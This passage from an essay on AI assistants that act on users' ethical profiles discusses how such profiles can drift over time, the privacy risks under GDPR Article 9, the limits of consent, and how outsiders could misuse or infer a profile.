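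Finding out how much this matters would require following people who delegate such choices for months or years. The effect probably depends on which choices they hand over. People exercise very little judgment when they tick the box for a carbon contribution yet again, and more when they decide about a stranger in need. Autili and colleagues describe HALO, a project that studies how to shift decisions from a system back to people on ethical grounds. An assistant built on that idea might sometimes ask Marta about a stranger even when it could predict her answer.

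A profile could also tie her to her past answers. Alfieri, Caroccia and Inverardi see it as a strength that the software acts on preferences set beforehand and depends less on the context. They have a point, since someone who has calmly decided against being tracked is better protected from a website that wears people down with pop-ups. But if she changes her mind, the software could keep acting on her old preferences. In the kidney studies, some people's weights seemed to shift within about eight days.

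Alfieri and colleagues therefore want the user and the software to keep updating the profile together. The updates should come only from Marta's answers and corrections, not from the assistant's own record. After the assistant has made a hundred swaps, that record would make her look generous whether or not she would have made any of them herself. It is also safer to give every rule a date after which the assistant asks her about it again.

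### Who else would want the profile

A record of what someone would do when nobody is watching is valuable to other people. An insurer might want to charge more to people whom Exosoul's first questionnaire labelled "opportunist", and an employer might prefer not to hire them. Autili and colleagues note that AI already supports personnel departments and decisions about loans and insurance. The label is a poor guide to behaviour, so it would often mislead insurers and employers, but an applicant could still lose a job over it.

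The pilot of the later questionnaire was anonymous, and its researchers didn't ask for informed consent. An assistant can't use anonymous profiles, because it has to match each profile to its user. This link makes the profile personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. For an assistant, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. The regulation doesn't define philosophical beliefs, so it is uncertain how much of an ethical profile the article covers. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "revealing" broadly in 2022, holding that Article 9 also covers information from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation.

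On that reading, a moral rule against buying animal products would probably qualify, but a willingness to let people go ahead in a queue probably wouldn't by itself. Thirteen such answers with reasons may still reveal an outlook that no single answer does, so a careful designer would protect the whole record. Some profiles also contain health data, which Article 9 covers explicitly. Memon and colleagues' robots, for instance, need information about their users' injuries and phobias.

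Consent is a limited safeguard. Alfieri, Caroccia and Inverardi admit that users have to give up some privacy to get a profile. They add that people can't meaningfully agree to a system they don't understand, and that too much information or too many choices can make consent useless. A job applicant who agrees to show an employer her profile may also feel she has no choice. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm from violations, including non-material harm, but compensation comes only after the employer has seen the profile.

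Exosoul's technical proposal is "active data", which would carry their own rules about use and sharing and destroy themselves if a recipient misused them. But self-destruction can't make a recipient forget what it has already read or copied. Not sending the profile at all is safer. Donati and colleagues mention keeping preferences in software that the user owns or with a third party she trusts. A website would then need only the decision.

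An assistant's decisions can also reveal its user's preferences. A company could send Marta's assistant a series of fake requests that appear to come from an elderly person, an injured person and a parent with a baby, and work out her priorities from the ones the assistant accepts. Limiting the number of requests and verifying who sends them would make this harder.

The most damaging entries are those in which people say they would break the law. Marta's assistant could never act on her admission that she would alter her exam grades, but a future employer who read it could hold it against her. The program should delete such an answer once it has used it to estimate how much the law matters to her.
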